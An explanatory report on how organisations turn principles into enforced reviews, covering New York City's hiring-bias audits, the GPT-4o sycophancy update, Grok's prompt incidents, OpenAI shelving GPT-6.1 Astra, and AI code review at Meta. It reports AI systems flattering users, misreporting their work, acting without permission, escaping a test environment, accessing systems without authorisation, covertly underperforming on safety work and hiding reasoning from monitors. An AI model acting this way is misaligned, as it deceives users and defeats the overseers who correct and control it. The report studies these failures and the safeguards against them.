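Documents can also improve faster than websites. Of the sites that got short audits from GDS, 8% had a fully compliant accessibility statement at first and 65% did by the end. An accurate statement is useful because it tells disabled visitors what will not work and whom to contact. But some organisations had copied the government's sample statement without adding their own details. A regulator that counted only compliant statements would therefore see a much larger improvement than the people using the sites.

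### New York City's bias audits

New York City has tried to improve hiring software mainly through publicity. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates how often the tool favours people of each sex and race. If the tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the impact ratio for women is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination.

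The law does not require any particular ratio, and employers do not have to fix a tool that does badly. The city hoped that candidates would avoid employers with biased tools, and that employers would choose fairer tools to avoid embarrassment or an investigation by federal regulators.

Candidates first have to find the audits. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) asked 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports, including two that employers supplied afterwards, and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool carries enough weight in the hiring decision. Each employer judges that for itself, so two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey,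 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

Publicity may even have discouraged employers from publishing bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many, and perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below that level. Several also said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A poor ratio could help a rejected candidate sue, so an employer's lawyers might reasonably prefer to risk the city's fine of up to $1,500 a day. One employer removed a report that contained ratios below 0.8, but nobody outside the company knows why.

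The law did affect at least one employer's behaviour. The company told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. That may have protected candidates from a biased tool, but nobody measured whether the company's other screening methods were fairer.

It is also hard to tell whether audited tools have improved. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting 116 audits published by employers, software vendors and auditors. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some employers or auditors had erased earlier results by posting a new audit at the same web address. Many audits also lacked data on some candidates' race or sex, and Gerchick and colleagues calculated that including those candidates could often have pushed a tool's ratio below 0.8.

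New York City barely enforced its AI hiring law. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined enforcement up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to its hotline never reached the responsible agency. Job candidates would also rarely know enough to complain, because they usually cannot see what software an employer uses or how much it affects the decision. The agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits.

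The regulator accepted documents that a closer reader would have questioned, as happened with Facebook's privacy assessments. It has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, which include interviewing employers and asking them to demonstrate their tools where appropriate. Better enforcement should produce more audits and more accurate ones. To get biased tools fixed, the city would probably also have to set a minimum ratio and require any employer that falls below it to publish a second audit by a fixed date.

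## When AI updates broke their makers' written principles

AI developers also have to turn principles into changes in their systems, and in 2025 three of their updates failed at different points in that process. One made ChatGPT flatter its users, although OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged flattery. The other two affected Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which posted material that xAI said went against the company's values. In September 2026, a review did stop a release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly in alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what people want.

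Most of the detail about these cases comes from the companies themselves, which usually explained what had happened only after users or journalists noticed a problem. As with privacy reviews, successes mostly go unreported, so the cases show how particular changes got through but can't be used to estimate how often reviews work.

### GPT-4o and the missing test for flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT. The new version praised users too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy.

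OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update went wrong. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it fits the Model Spec and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data.

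Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.20 points above a flattering one, and two new changes add 0.12 and 0.15 points to the flattering answer. The honest answer still scores higher with either change alone, but with both, the flattering answer leads by 0.07 points and training starts to favour it. A team that reviewed the two changes separately could reasonably approve both.

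Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests on the combined model, covering skills such as maths and coding, as well as chat and personality. The results generally looked good. A small group of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, and they seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

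OpenAI also asks experienced staff to spend time talking to each new model. Some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off, although several were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and launched the update. Willison (2025) wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, that this appeared to be the biggest mistake.

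The check failed first, because no test measured what the principle discouraged, and then the decision failed. The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it seemed, partly because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward signal had trained the model to improve. A model trained this way will probably score well with users whether its answers have become more helpful or just more flattering. The testers' doubts were vaguer than the ratings, but the model had not been trained to win the testers' approval.

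By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. The company edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

### What OpenAI has done since

OpenAI promised several changes to its process:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to the launch process, and improve its other automated tests and A/B tests.
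- It would treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. It would do so even if the evidence was only a proxy measure or a tester's impression, and even if users liked the model.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model early and give feedback.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

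There is good evidence that OpenAI kept the first promise, at least initially. The GPT-5 system card, its August 2025 public report on the model's safety tests, included a sycophancy score. The main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). OpenAI had also used this kind of score as a reward signal in training, so the result is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. A separate early measurement of real conversations is more convincing. It found that sycophancy had fallen by 69% in conversations with free users and 75% in those with paying users.

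Bad behaviour can now block a model before its public release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) for the model describes an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 of its own staff's tasks in Codex, its coding tool, and GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the previous model. These simulations should be a better guide to real use than invented questions, but they cover coding and show very little about flattery.

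The same document acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, because it has more control over the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read and is less likely to put incriminating information there. OpenAI released the model anyway, pointing out that most of this evidence came from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade monitoring. So a model can get worse in one respect and still pass, which is reasonable if somebody weighs the loss openly. But this was a major launch, and the promise also covered small updates.

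It is much harder to tell how often OpenAI has used volunteers, or whether a tester's impression has ever stopped a launch when the numbers looked good. The promise to let such impressions stop a launch addresses what went wrong in April 2025 most directly. It is also the hardest to keep, because a manager would have to disappoint users over a colleague's sense that a model felt wrong.

### The Grok edit that bypassed review

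At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody at xAI edited the system prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. Grok then began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects, such as a baseball player's salary or how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service. Two days later, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports, xAI said that the edit had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, violated the company's internal policies and core values, and circumvented its review process.

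If that account is right, the process failed at the decision stage, because the edit reached users without the required approval. A reviewer could have caught the problem by reading the new line, without a sophisticated test.

xAI had been here before. In February 2025 somebody had edited Grok's prompt to make it ignore sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had acted without approval. Yet three months later an employee could still change the prompt alone. A rule that staff must get a review is weak if the software will accept an edit without one.

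After the May incident, xAI promised to add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, to publish its system prompts on GitHub, and to set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

The first measure could prevent a repeat if xAI built it into the software. For example, Grok's servers could load a prompt only if two people had signed it, much as Meta's data warehouse releases data only to a query with a valid token. But this would only stop an employee acting alone. Company leaders who wanted Grok to take a political line could find a second person to sign.

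Publishing the prompts would make an unapproved change harder to hide, provided the published text is what Grok receives. An employee who could get an unapproved prompt past a reviewer might also be able to leave the published copy unchanged. Outsiders would then see strange answers but an ordinary prompt, and couldn't tell which part of the system caused them.

According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), tests in April found that Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder suspected that xAI was using other controls, such as further training. An ordinary model update or different search results might also explain the change. An xAI engineer replied "Good point" when somebody asked the company to be more open about such controls.

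The monitoring team could only shorten an incident, because it would start work after users had seen the bad answers.

### The old instructions that returned in July

Less than two months later, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X. On 12 July 2025, xAI said the cause was an update to code "upstream" of the Grok bot, meaning code that prepares material before it reaches the model. The language model itself had not changed. For 16 hours, the update made Grok follow instructions from obsolete code, which made it susceptible to users' posts, including extremist ones.

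xAI then ran experiments to find out which instructions were responsible, and identified three. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. According to xAI, Grok sometimes put engaging the user ahead of its core values. If the earlier posts in a thread were hateful, Grok tended to match them.

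The second instruction sounds harmless, and most people would approve of it for a customer service bot. A reviewer would have had to imagine a thread full of extremists to see the danger. A behavioural test could have found the problem more easily by placing the whole bot in a few hundred threads, some of them hateful, and counting how often it joined in. xAI did something like this after the incident to find the instructions responsible. It did not say whether anybody had reviewed the update or tested the bot's replies beforehand. If there was a test, it missed the problem, so the failure was most likely in the check.

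The controls xAI had promised in May dealt with employees who edited the prompt without permission, but the instructions in this incident came in through a code update. Outsiders could read the published prompts. A version from early July included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted that line on 8 July, and many people blamed it at the time. But xAI's own experiments pointed to other instructions, and outsiders could not repeat those experiments without the rest of the system.

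xAI said that it had removed the obsolete code, restructured the system and would publish the new prompt. To prevent similar failures, it would also need to run the same behavioural test after any change that can alter what the model reads, including changes to code that nobody thinks of as part of the AI.

### The release that OpenAI stopped

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But on 28 September, Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI had dropped the release because the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services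 when this might be unsafe.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence may have caused both the improvement and the unauthorised behaviour, because an agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle will finish more tasks, but some of those obstacles will be deliberate limits. GPT-4o posed a similar problem, since users liked the version that flattered them.

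The effect of this review is unusually clear because OpenAI had a finished model and a planned release date, but did not release the model to users. Few of the privacy assessments discussed earlier left such a plain record. It is less clear how the model users got instead compares. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026). If OpenAI published both models' scores on the same tests for deception and staying within scope, outsiders could see how much the review had improved the product and how far GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen below the bar.

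Giving up a more capable model weeks before its launch is expensive, so sceptics about reviews would have found this decision harder to predict. But they do expect companies to fix what could embarrass them, and OpenAI had just had two embarrassing incidents. In July its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September it disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, and it paused training of its most advanced models. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) notes that press reports did not connect GPT-6.1 Astra with the government websites. Still, OpenAI had strong reasons not to release an agent that exceeded its instructions, and the heads of AI companies were due at the White House the next day. Without these pressures, OpenAI might have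 decided differently.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company now controls its most advanced models from training to release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model moves from research in an isolated environment to use by OpenAI's staff, and then to public release. Before each move, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review. OpenAI may withhold a release or stop training if the evidence is insufficient.

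### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The draft requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

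That last requirement is concrete enough to test. A tester could give a model a job that it can complete only by breaking a rule, and count how often it stops. GPT-6.1 Astra might well have done badly on such a test. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and intended a revised version to guide development from 2027, so it is too early to credit Microsoft with following the draft or blame the company for breaking it.

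### Authority, measurement and timing

| Case | Step that failed | What the company tested first | When it acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Check, then decision | Skills, chat quality and user ratings, but not flattery | Three days after the rollout began |
| Grok, May 2025 | Decision, because the edit bypassed review | Probably nothing | After users noticed |
| Grok, July 2025 | Probably the check | Not disclosed | After 16 hours |
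| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | None known | Deception and staying within scope, among other things | Before release |

Measurement seems to explain most of the difference between OpenAI's two decisions. In 2025 the people with doubts had only an impression that something was off, and the metrics were good. In 2026 they had poor results on tests of the behaviour that worried them, and the previous model had done better. A manager can dismiss an impression much more easily than a measured decline. This fits the engineers' view that a principle has little effect until somebody writes a test for it, though the test also has to be large enough to detect the change.

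In May, an xAI employee could change the prompt without any testing, so better tests would not have helped. More importantly, the reviewer needed the power to block an edit.

Reviewers at OpenAI have gained influence, but they don't clearly have the final say. Under the company's framework for severe risks, internal safety advisers make recommendations and company leaders make the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A safety committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation oversees decisions at each stage. This kind of arrangement can work well while leaders are inclined to listen to reviewers, as it did for Homeland Security's privacy office under Nuala O'Connor Kelly. Judging by GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI's leaders seem to have been inclined to listen in September 2026.

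Outside scrutiny might make this less dependent on the leadership's mood. In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot in which four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on publication, conflicts of interest and settling disputes. These assessors are supposed to examine the models themselves, whereas PwC examined Facebook's description of its own privacy programme. It is too early to know whether they will change a release, and much will depend on who decides what they may examine.

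Timing limited what each company could do. OpenAI found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra after paying to train it, so the company could release the model, try to repair it or abandon it. With GPT-4o, OpenAI found the fault even later and first responded by adding instructions to the system prompt, the sort of marginal repair that Bamberger and Mulligan would expect from a late review.

Monitoring after release is a useful backstop, but its speed depends on how easy the problem is to recognise and how quickly somebody acts. On 20 September 2026, one of OpenAI's agents in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. As 日本時事新聞 reports, a monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, and it stops a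 job automatically when a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. Flattery is harder to recognise, and OpenAI needed two days of user feedback and other data to be sure that something was wrong with GPT-4o.

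## Can AI systems do the reviewing?

AI systems already approve many routine code changes without a human reviewer, and Meta uses them to review new features for privacy and safety risks. They are clearly faster than people and can review many more changes. There is much less evidence that they detect when a change breaks a principle, partly because the companies that use them mostly publish figures on speed and malfunctions.

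### More code for the same reviewers

Companies are handing reviews to AI largely because AI has made code so easy to write. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the amount of code in each human-submitted change at Meta rose by 105.9% in a year, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Each developer was therefore probably submitting about three times as much code as a year earlier. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the increase in the number of changes to AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

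Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. In a survey of 239 practitioners in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 61.1% said they needed more evidence to approve an AI-written change than a human-written one. If they still had doubts at the end of a review, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions labelled as the work of a person or an AI. The label had no detectable effect, and developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. The paper also cites a study that found many AI-written pull requests get no review at all. A fair test of an AI reviewer would therefore compare it with the hurried review that a change would otherwise get, or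 with no review.

### Principles in coding agents' instructions

Some developers try to prevent problems earlier by writing principles into the instruction files that their coding agents read. A file may apply to a whole project or explain how to do a single task, in which case it is often called a skill. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) studied 40,079 such files from 8,893 public GitHub repositories. They classified the files with language models and checked samples by hand.

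Gao and colleagues found ethics-related statements in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the repositories. These shares are high partly because the researchers counted any instruction that matched one of Australia's eight AI ethics principles, even if it was also ordinary good practice, such as keeping passwords out of published code.

The instructions are much more concrete than the principles. One file forbids the agent to delete or weaken tests just to make them pass. Another limits agents to ten pull requests per operator per day so that human reviewers can keep up. But developers had narrowed some of the principles. Gao and colleagues closely read 93 files that dealt with fairness. The files were mostly about translating text and making software accessible, and none mentioned discrimination or bias. Waldman's engineers had similarly narrowed privacy to encryption.

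Of the 95 accountability files in the sample, 60% included an instruction for the agent to get a person's approval before acting, but only 16% included one for a person to review its output. Approval is a weaker check because an engineer can approve an agent's code submission without reading the code. If she gets 40 approval requests a day, she will probably stop looking closely at most of them.

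Gao and colleagues did not test whether agents obey these files. An agent reads its instructions alongside other text, some of which may contradict them. A few projects use settings or hooks, which are scripts that run automatically and can block an action, but these and similar configuration files made up only 1.4% of the files with ethics-related statements. The true share of enforced rules may be higher, since a script can block a harmful command without mentioning ethics. Still, most of the rules that Gao and colleagues found have the same weakness as xAI's review policy, which an employee could break because the software did not enforce it.

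A team could fairly easily measure whether an agent obeys an instruction not to weaken tests. It could give the agent a coding task with a faulty test that no correct program can pass, and run the task 100 times with the instruction and 100 times without it. If the agent weakens the test 20 times without the instruction and five times with it, the instruction is worth keeping, but the team should also stop the agent from editing test files without permission.

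### How Meta's RADAR approves a change

Meta's system for approving code changes is called RADAR, for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review. Adams and colleagues, who work at Meta, describe how a change passes through it:

1. RADAR sorts changes by who or what wrote them. If a conventional program makes the same mechanical edit in many places, Meta can approve the program once and accept all its changes. RADAR checks AI-written changes individually.
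2. It looks at the source's record. Meta's coding agent works from runbooks, which are prepared prompts for tasks such as removing unused code. A runbook qualifies only if its changes caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and people rarely rejected or reversed them. Each runbook also has a daily limit.
3. Fixed rules exclude some changes, including those to open-source code and to code covered by financial reporting law.
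4. A machine-learning model predicts how likely the change is to cause an incident. Changes from the most trusted runbooks must usually be among the safest 50%, and those from other AI sources among the safest 20%. For human-written changes, the usual limit is the safest 5%.
5. A language model reads the change and looks for signs of safety or risk. Safe edits include formatting, new tests and extra logging. Signs of risk include bugs, slow code and security flaws. The model must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that everything in the change is safe, and any sign of risk sends the change to a person.
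6. An approved AI-written change takes effect after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. A human author can merge an approved change immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. If the change meets stricter criteria, nobody has to review it at all.

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. It handled up to 25,000 a day. The median review time was 35% lower than for changes that people reviewed. Adams and colleagues also report that the median time to close a change was "over 330%" lower, which is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100%. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took several times as long.

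Other projects are adopting the idea. PyTorch (2026), a widely used open-source library for building AI models, announced in May that it would build its own version. It planned to limit automatic approval to changes by maintainers who could already approve edits to the same files. The system, called GreenLight, was in use by November, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have described similar methods that leave risky changes to people.

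### Why few incidents prove little

Developers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate of other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. RADAR chooses the easy cases, so these rates don't show that it is a better reviewer than a person.

The risk score alone could produce a large difference. Adams and colleagues say, as an example, that the riskiest 10% of changes might include 60% of those that cause incidents. If 100 out of 10,000 changes cause incidents, 60 of them would be among the riskiest 1,000 (6%) and 40 among the other 9,000 (about 0.4%). The low-scoring changes would then cause incidents about 13 times less often, even if both groups were reviewed in the same way. RADAR also favours simple edits such as formatting, which could explain much of the remaining difference.

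Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random. They also say that experts examined the incidents, and seem to mean that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. That is better evidence, but the experts judged this in hindsight, and the paper gives no details. A stronger test would be to take changes that RADAR was about to approve, send a random half to human reviewers, and compare the results.

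Meta expanded the system by relaxing one risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues say safety did not get worse, but they report only overall rates, so readers can't tell whether the newly eligible changes caused more problems than the earlier ones.

Even a perfect incident record would not show that the changes followed Meta's principles, because a change can do harm without crashing anything, as the update that made GPT-4o flatter users did. For example, RADAR treats new logging as a sign of safety. Extra logs do help engineers find bugs, but a new log might also record a user's religion, which Meta's privacy tools are supposed to track. Meta's separate checks, including those that run through PrivacyLib, may catch this. A company that copied RADAR without such checks would have an AI reviewer that favours some changes that should worry a privacy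 reviewer.

### Language models with a checklist

An AI reviewer could instead check changes directly against written rules. Abrokwah and Ghaleb (2026) tested this in *How Compliant Are GitHub Actions Workflows?*, using the files that control automated tasks on GitHub. These tasks often include the tests that a change must pass, so a badly written file can weaken a gate. Abrokwah and Ghaleb turned GitHub's documentation into 30 criteria and asked four fairly small language models to check 95 files against each one. Each model had 2,850 questions to answer with "yes", "no" or "not applicable".

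The models often disagreed. All four gave the same answer to 27% of the questions and three of the four agreed on another 39%, which left 988 questions in dispute. Their agreement score was 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They were least consistent on some of the criteria where mistakes could do the most damage, agreeing on only 55% of questions about security and 33% of those about permissions, compared with 91% of those about dividing work into separate parts.

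The models also reported many violations of rules that did not apply. They flagged some files for not checking user input when those files accepted none. They also tended to flag files without security scanning, whatever the file was for. Some reported a violation when a file did not pin a local component to a specific version, which GitHub does not allow. Engineers who get many comments like these will probably start ignoring the correct ones too.

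Abrokwah and Ghaleb then used GPT-5, a stronger model, to settle the disputes. Its answer matched a majority in 564 cases, which left 424 for people to review. Those 424 were 43% of the disputed questions and 15% of the total. They checked only 79 by hand and set the other 345 aside. They describe this as an 81% reduction in manual work, but the reduction came from checking a sample. A company that needed an answer to every question would still have to review all 424.

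The accuracy figures are worse, and rather confusing. On 295 answers that the researchers checked by hand, the best model was right 49% of the time and GPT-5 48%. These answers seem to come from the disputed questions, so accuracy on ordinary questions was probably higher. But Abrokwah and Ghaleb also say that GPT-5 matched expert judgement in 87% of the 79 cases, and do not explain the difference. Gemma, which had the highest agreement rate, was right on only 25% of the hand-checked answers. A company therefore cannot treat a reviewer's usual agreement with other models as proof that it is accurate.

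Newer models would probably do better, since GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and the other four were small even then. But whether a rule applies can depend on facts that are not in the file, and a stronger model would still need those facts. For example, a behaviour document's rule that an AI should give balanced answers on political questions may apply to a prompt for a news assistant but not to one for a debating game, and the file may not show which the prompt is for.

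### Meta's automated risk reviews

Meta has also automated much of its review of whether new features could invade privacy, harm children or spread false information. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported for NPR that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Until then, human reviewers had done nearly all this work. According to internal documents, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases get an "instant decision" that listed risks and requirements. Before launch, the team would confirm that it had met the requirements. A person would review the project if it involved new risks or the team asked for human review.

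Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. But the documents showed that it was considering automation for sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". He pointed out that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and their bosses do not mainly judge them on privacy.

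Krieger's objection is strong because an AI that reads only a team's answers depends on what the team tells it. Waldman met engineers who had been told to tick "no" in every box, and an AI that relied on those answers would approve their projects faster than any person could. A system that also reads the code could detect that a feature collects location data even if the team said on the form that it doesn't.

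Meta says it now uses AI for some of its reviewing. Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that the system scans proposals and looks for problems while engineers are still writing code. In most cases, he says, AI does a first pass and experts double-check its accuracy. It is unclear whether the experts check every decision or only a sample. He says the goal is to make manual processes "the fallback — not the default".

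Meta has fewer people to do the checking since it cut jobs in its risk organisation in October 2025 (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*). Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* reports that the cuts affected more than 100 people in privacy and risk teams. In a memo to staff, Protti credited a "more consistent and automated process".

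Meta's *Privacy progress update* says the company reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month. Meta has hundreds of reusable requirements, such as deleting a user's data within a certain time of a request, and continuously checks that the technical solutions work. If existing requirements do not cover a new product, senior experts decide what to do and turn the decision into a requirement. Meta also says that privacy is now part of how it evaluates engineers, which would partly answer Krieger if it affects their pay and promotion.

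This arrangement matches much of the engineers' view, including specific requirements and checks during development. But Meta does not say how many features the reviews changed, how often the AI missed a risk that an expert later found, or how often product teams asked for a human review. The AI also fills in some of the documentation, which saves time. But if one AI system writes the assessment and another approves it, a company can produce a flawless record without anyone thinking about the product.

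Meta may be able to measure the effect of automating reviews. According to documents NPR saw, decisions about products and data in the European Union would stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland. If people still do more of the reviewing there, Meta could compare the changes each process led to in the same features.

Meta's experience with content moderation suggests that high average accuracy would not be enough to show that an AI system can review products well. The company says its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people when they act against posts that break its rules, and find 10% more violations. But *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees say AI moderation often misses nuance, especially in languages other than English. Both accounts could be true if the systems do better on most posts and much worse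 on some. An AI product reviewer could likewise handle ordinary features well but miss an unusual risk to a small group of users.

### What AI review can do better

AI review still has advantages, and the biggest is probably coverage. An AI system can read every small edit, which a privacy office can't, and compare the product with the version the office last approved.

An AI reviewer can also respond while the engineer still remembers the code, as Infer did at Facebook. The web-hosting company Vercel lets an AI agent review and merge 58% of the changes to one of its largest codebases. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026) report in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* that average merge time fell from 29 hours to 10.9. Vercel was describing its own system, and faster merges are not necessarily better. But a review that takes minutes can influence a change that would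 never have waited a week for an expert.

A single model can be more consistent than a group of people, as the accessibility agents that Mishra and colleagues tested were. But replacing the model may change the review standard even if nobody edits a rule, as the disagreements between the models in Abrokwah and Ghaleb's study suggest.

AI review probably costs less per change, though the saving shrinks if people have to handle many false alarms. An AI reviewer also avoids Waldman's "access trap", since it does not need colleagues to keep inviting it to meetings. But managers who find it too strict can relax its limits. Bamberger and Mulligan's concern about authority would then apply to whoever sets those limits.

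These advantages are a good reason to let AI comment on every change and hold up suspicious ones. Letting it approve changes alone is riskier, because a missed problem then goes straight to users. This is safer for formatting changes than for changes to a system prompt or reward signal, whose effects even an excellent reviewer may be unable to predict from the text.

### Testing the reviewer on known cases

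A company should test an AI reviewer before relying on it, because the reviewer can approve work confidently without having checked it properly. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had covertly underperformed on some safety work.

The company can test the reviewer by giving it changes whose effects are already known. Some should be changes that broke a principle, and others should look similar but be harmless, so that a reviewer can't score well by flagging everything. The company should mix these cases into ordinary work and describe some as safety reviews and others as routine ones. It should use unpublished cases where possible, because a model may have learned about a famous failure, such as Grok's, during training. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the reviewer's model or instructions.

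## How to review one change to an AI system, worked through

The procedure below is a proposal that combines the earlier findings on privacy, accessibility and software review. Nobody has published results for the whole procedure, so how well it would work is unknown.

Suppose a company runs a chat assistant and has written the principle "do not flatter the user". An engineer proposes adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signal. She has a good reason, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI made the same point after a similar change had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Her one-line edit to a configuration file gives the ratings a weight of 0.1.

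### Deciding which changes need review

The company should use software to decide whether a change needs review, based on which files it touches, rather than rely on the engineer to declare whether her change could cause flattery. Like the engineers Waldman described, she might tick "no" even if she were honest. Edits to system prompts, reward signals, training data, tool permissions, the model version or any code that prepares text for the model should trigger a review, but a new colour for the send button should not.

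The review should start before the company pays for a full training run, while the engineer can still easily change the design. She could train one small model with the ratings and another without them. This trial might not predict the results of the full run, so the company would also have to test the final model.

A list of triggers may not work as well for AI as it does for privacy. A privacy office can list the kinds of personal data that matter, but almost anything can alter a model's behaviour, and a supplier can update a rented model without any edit to the company's files. So the company should also test the live assistant every week, even if nobody has submitted a change.

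### Turning the principle into observable claims

The accessibility criteria let two librarians show within minutes that vendors' claims were wrong. "Do not flatter" needs similar claims that an answer can fail:

1. If a user disputes a correct answer without giving a reason, the assistant keeps its answer.
2. The assistant judges a piece of work equally favourably whether the user says that she wrote it or that a stranger did.
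3. If a user asks for an opinion on a plan with a fatal flaw, the assistant mentions the flaw.

The team also needs to define exceptions. The assistant may change its mind when the user offers evidence, praise work that is good, and write a gushing wedding toast on request. Examples near the boundary help most. Suppose a user shares a clumsy poem she wants to read at her father's funeral and asks what the assistant thinks. An answer that praises the poem's sincerity and suggests cutting the weak second verse would pass, but one that calls it a masterpiece would fail.

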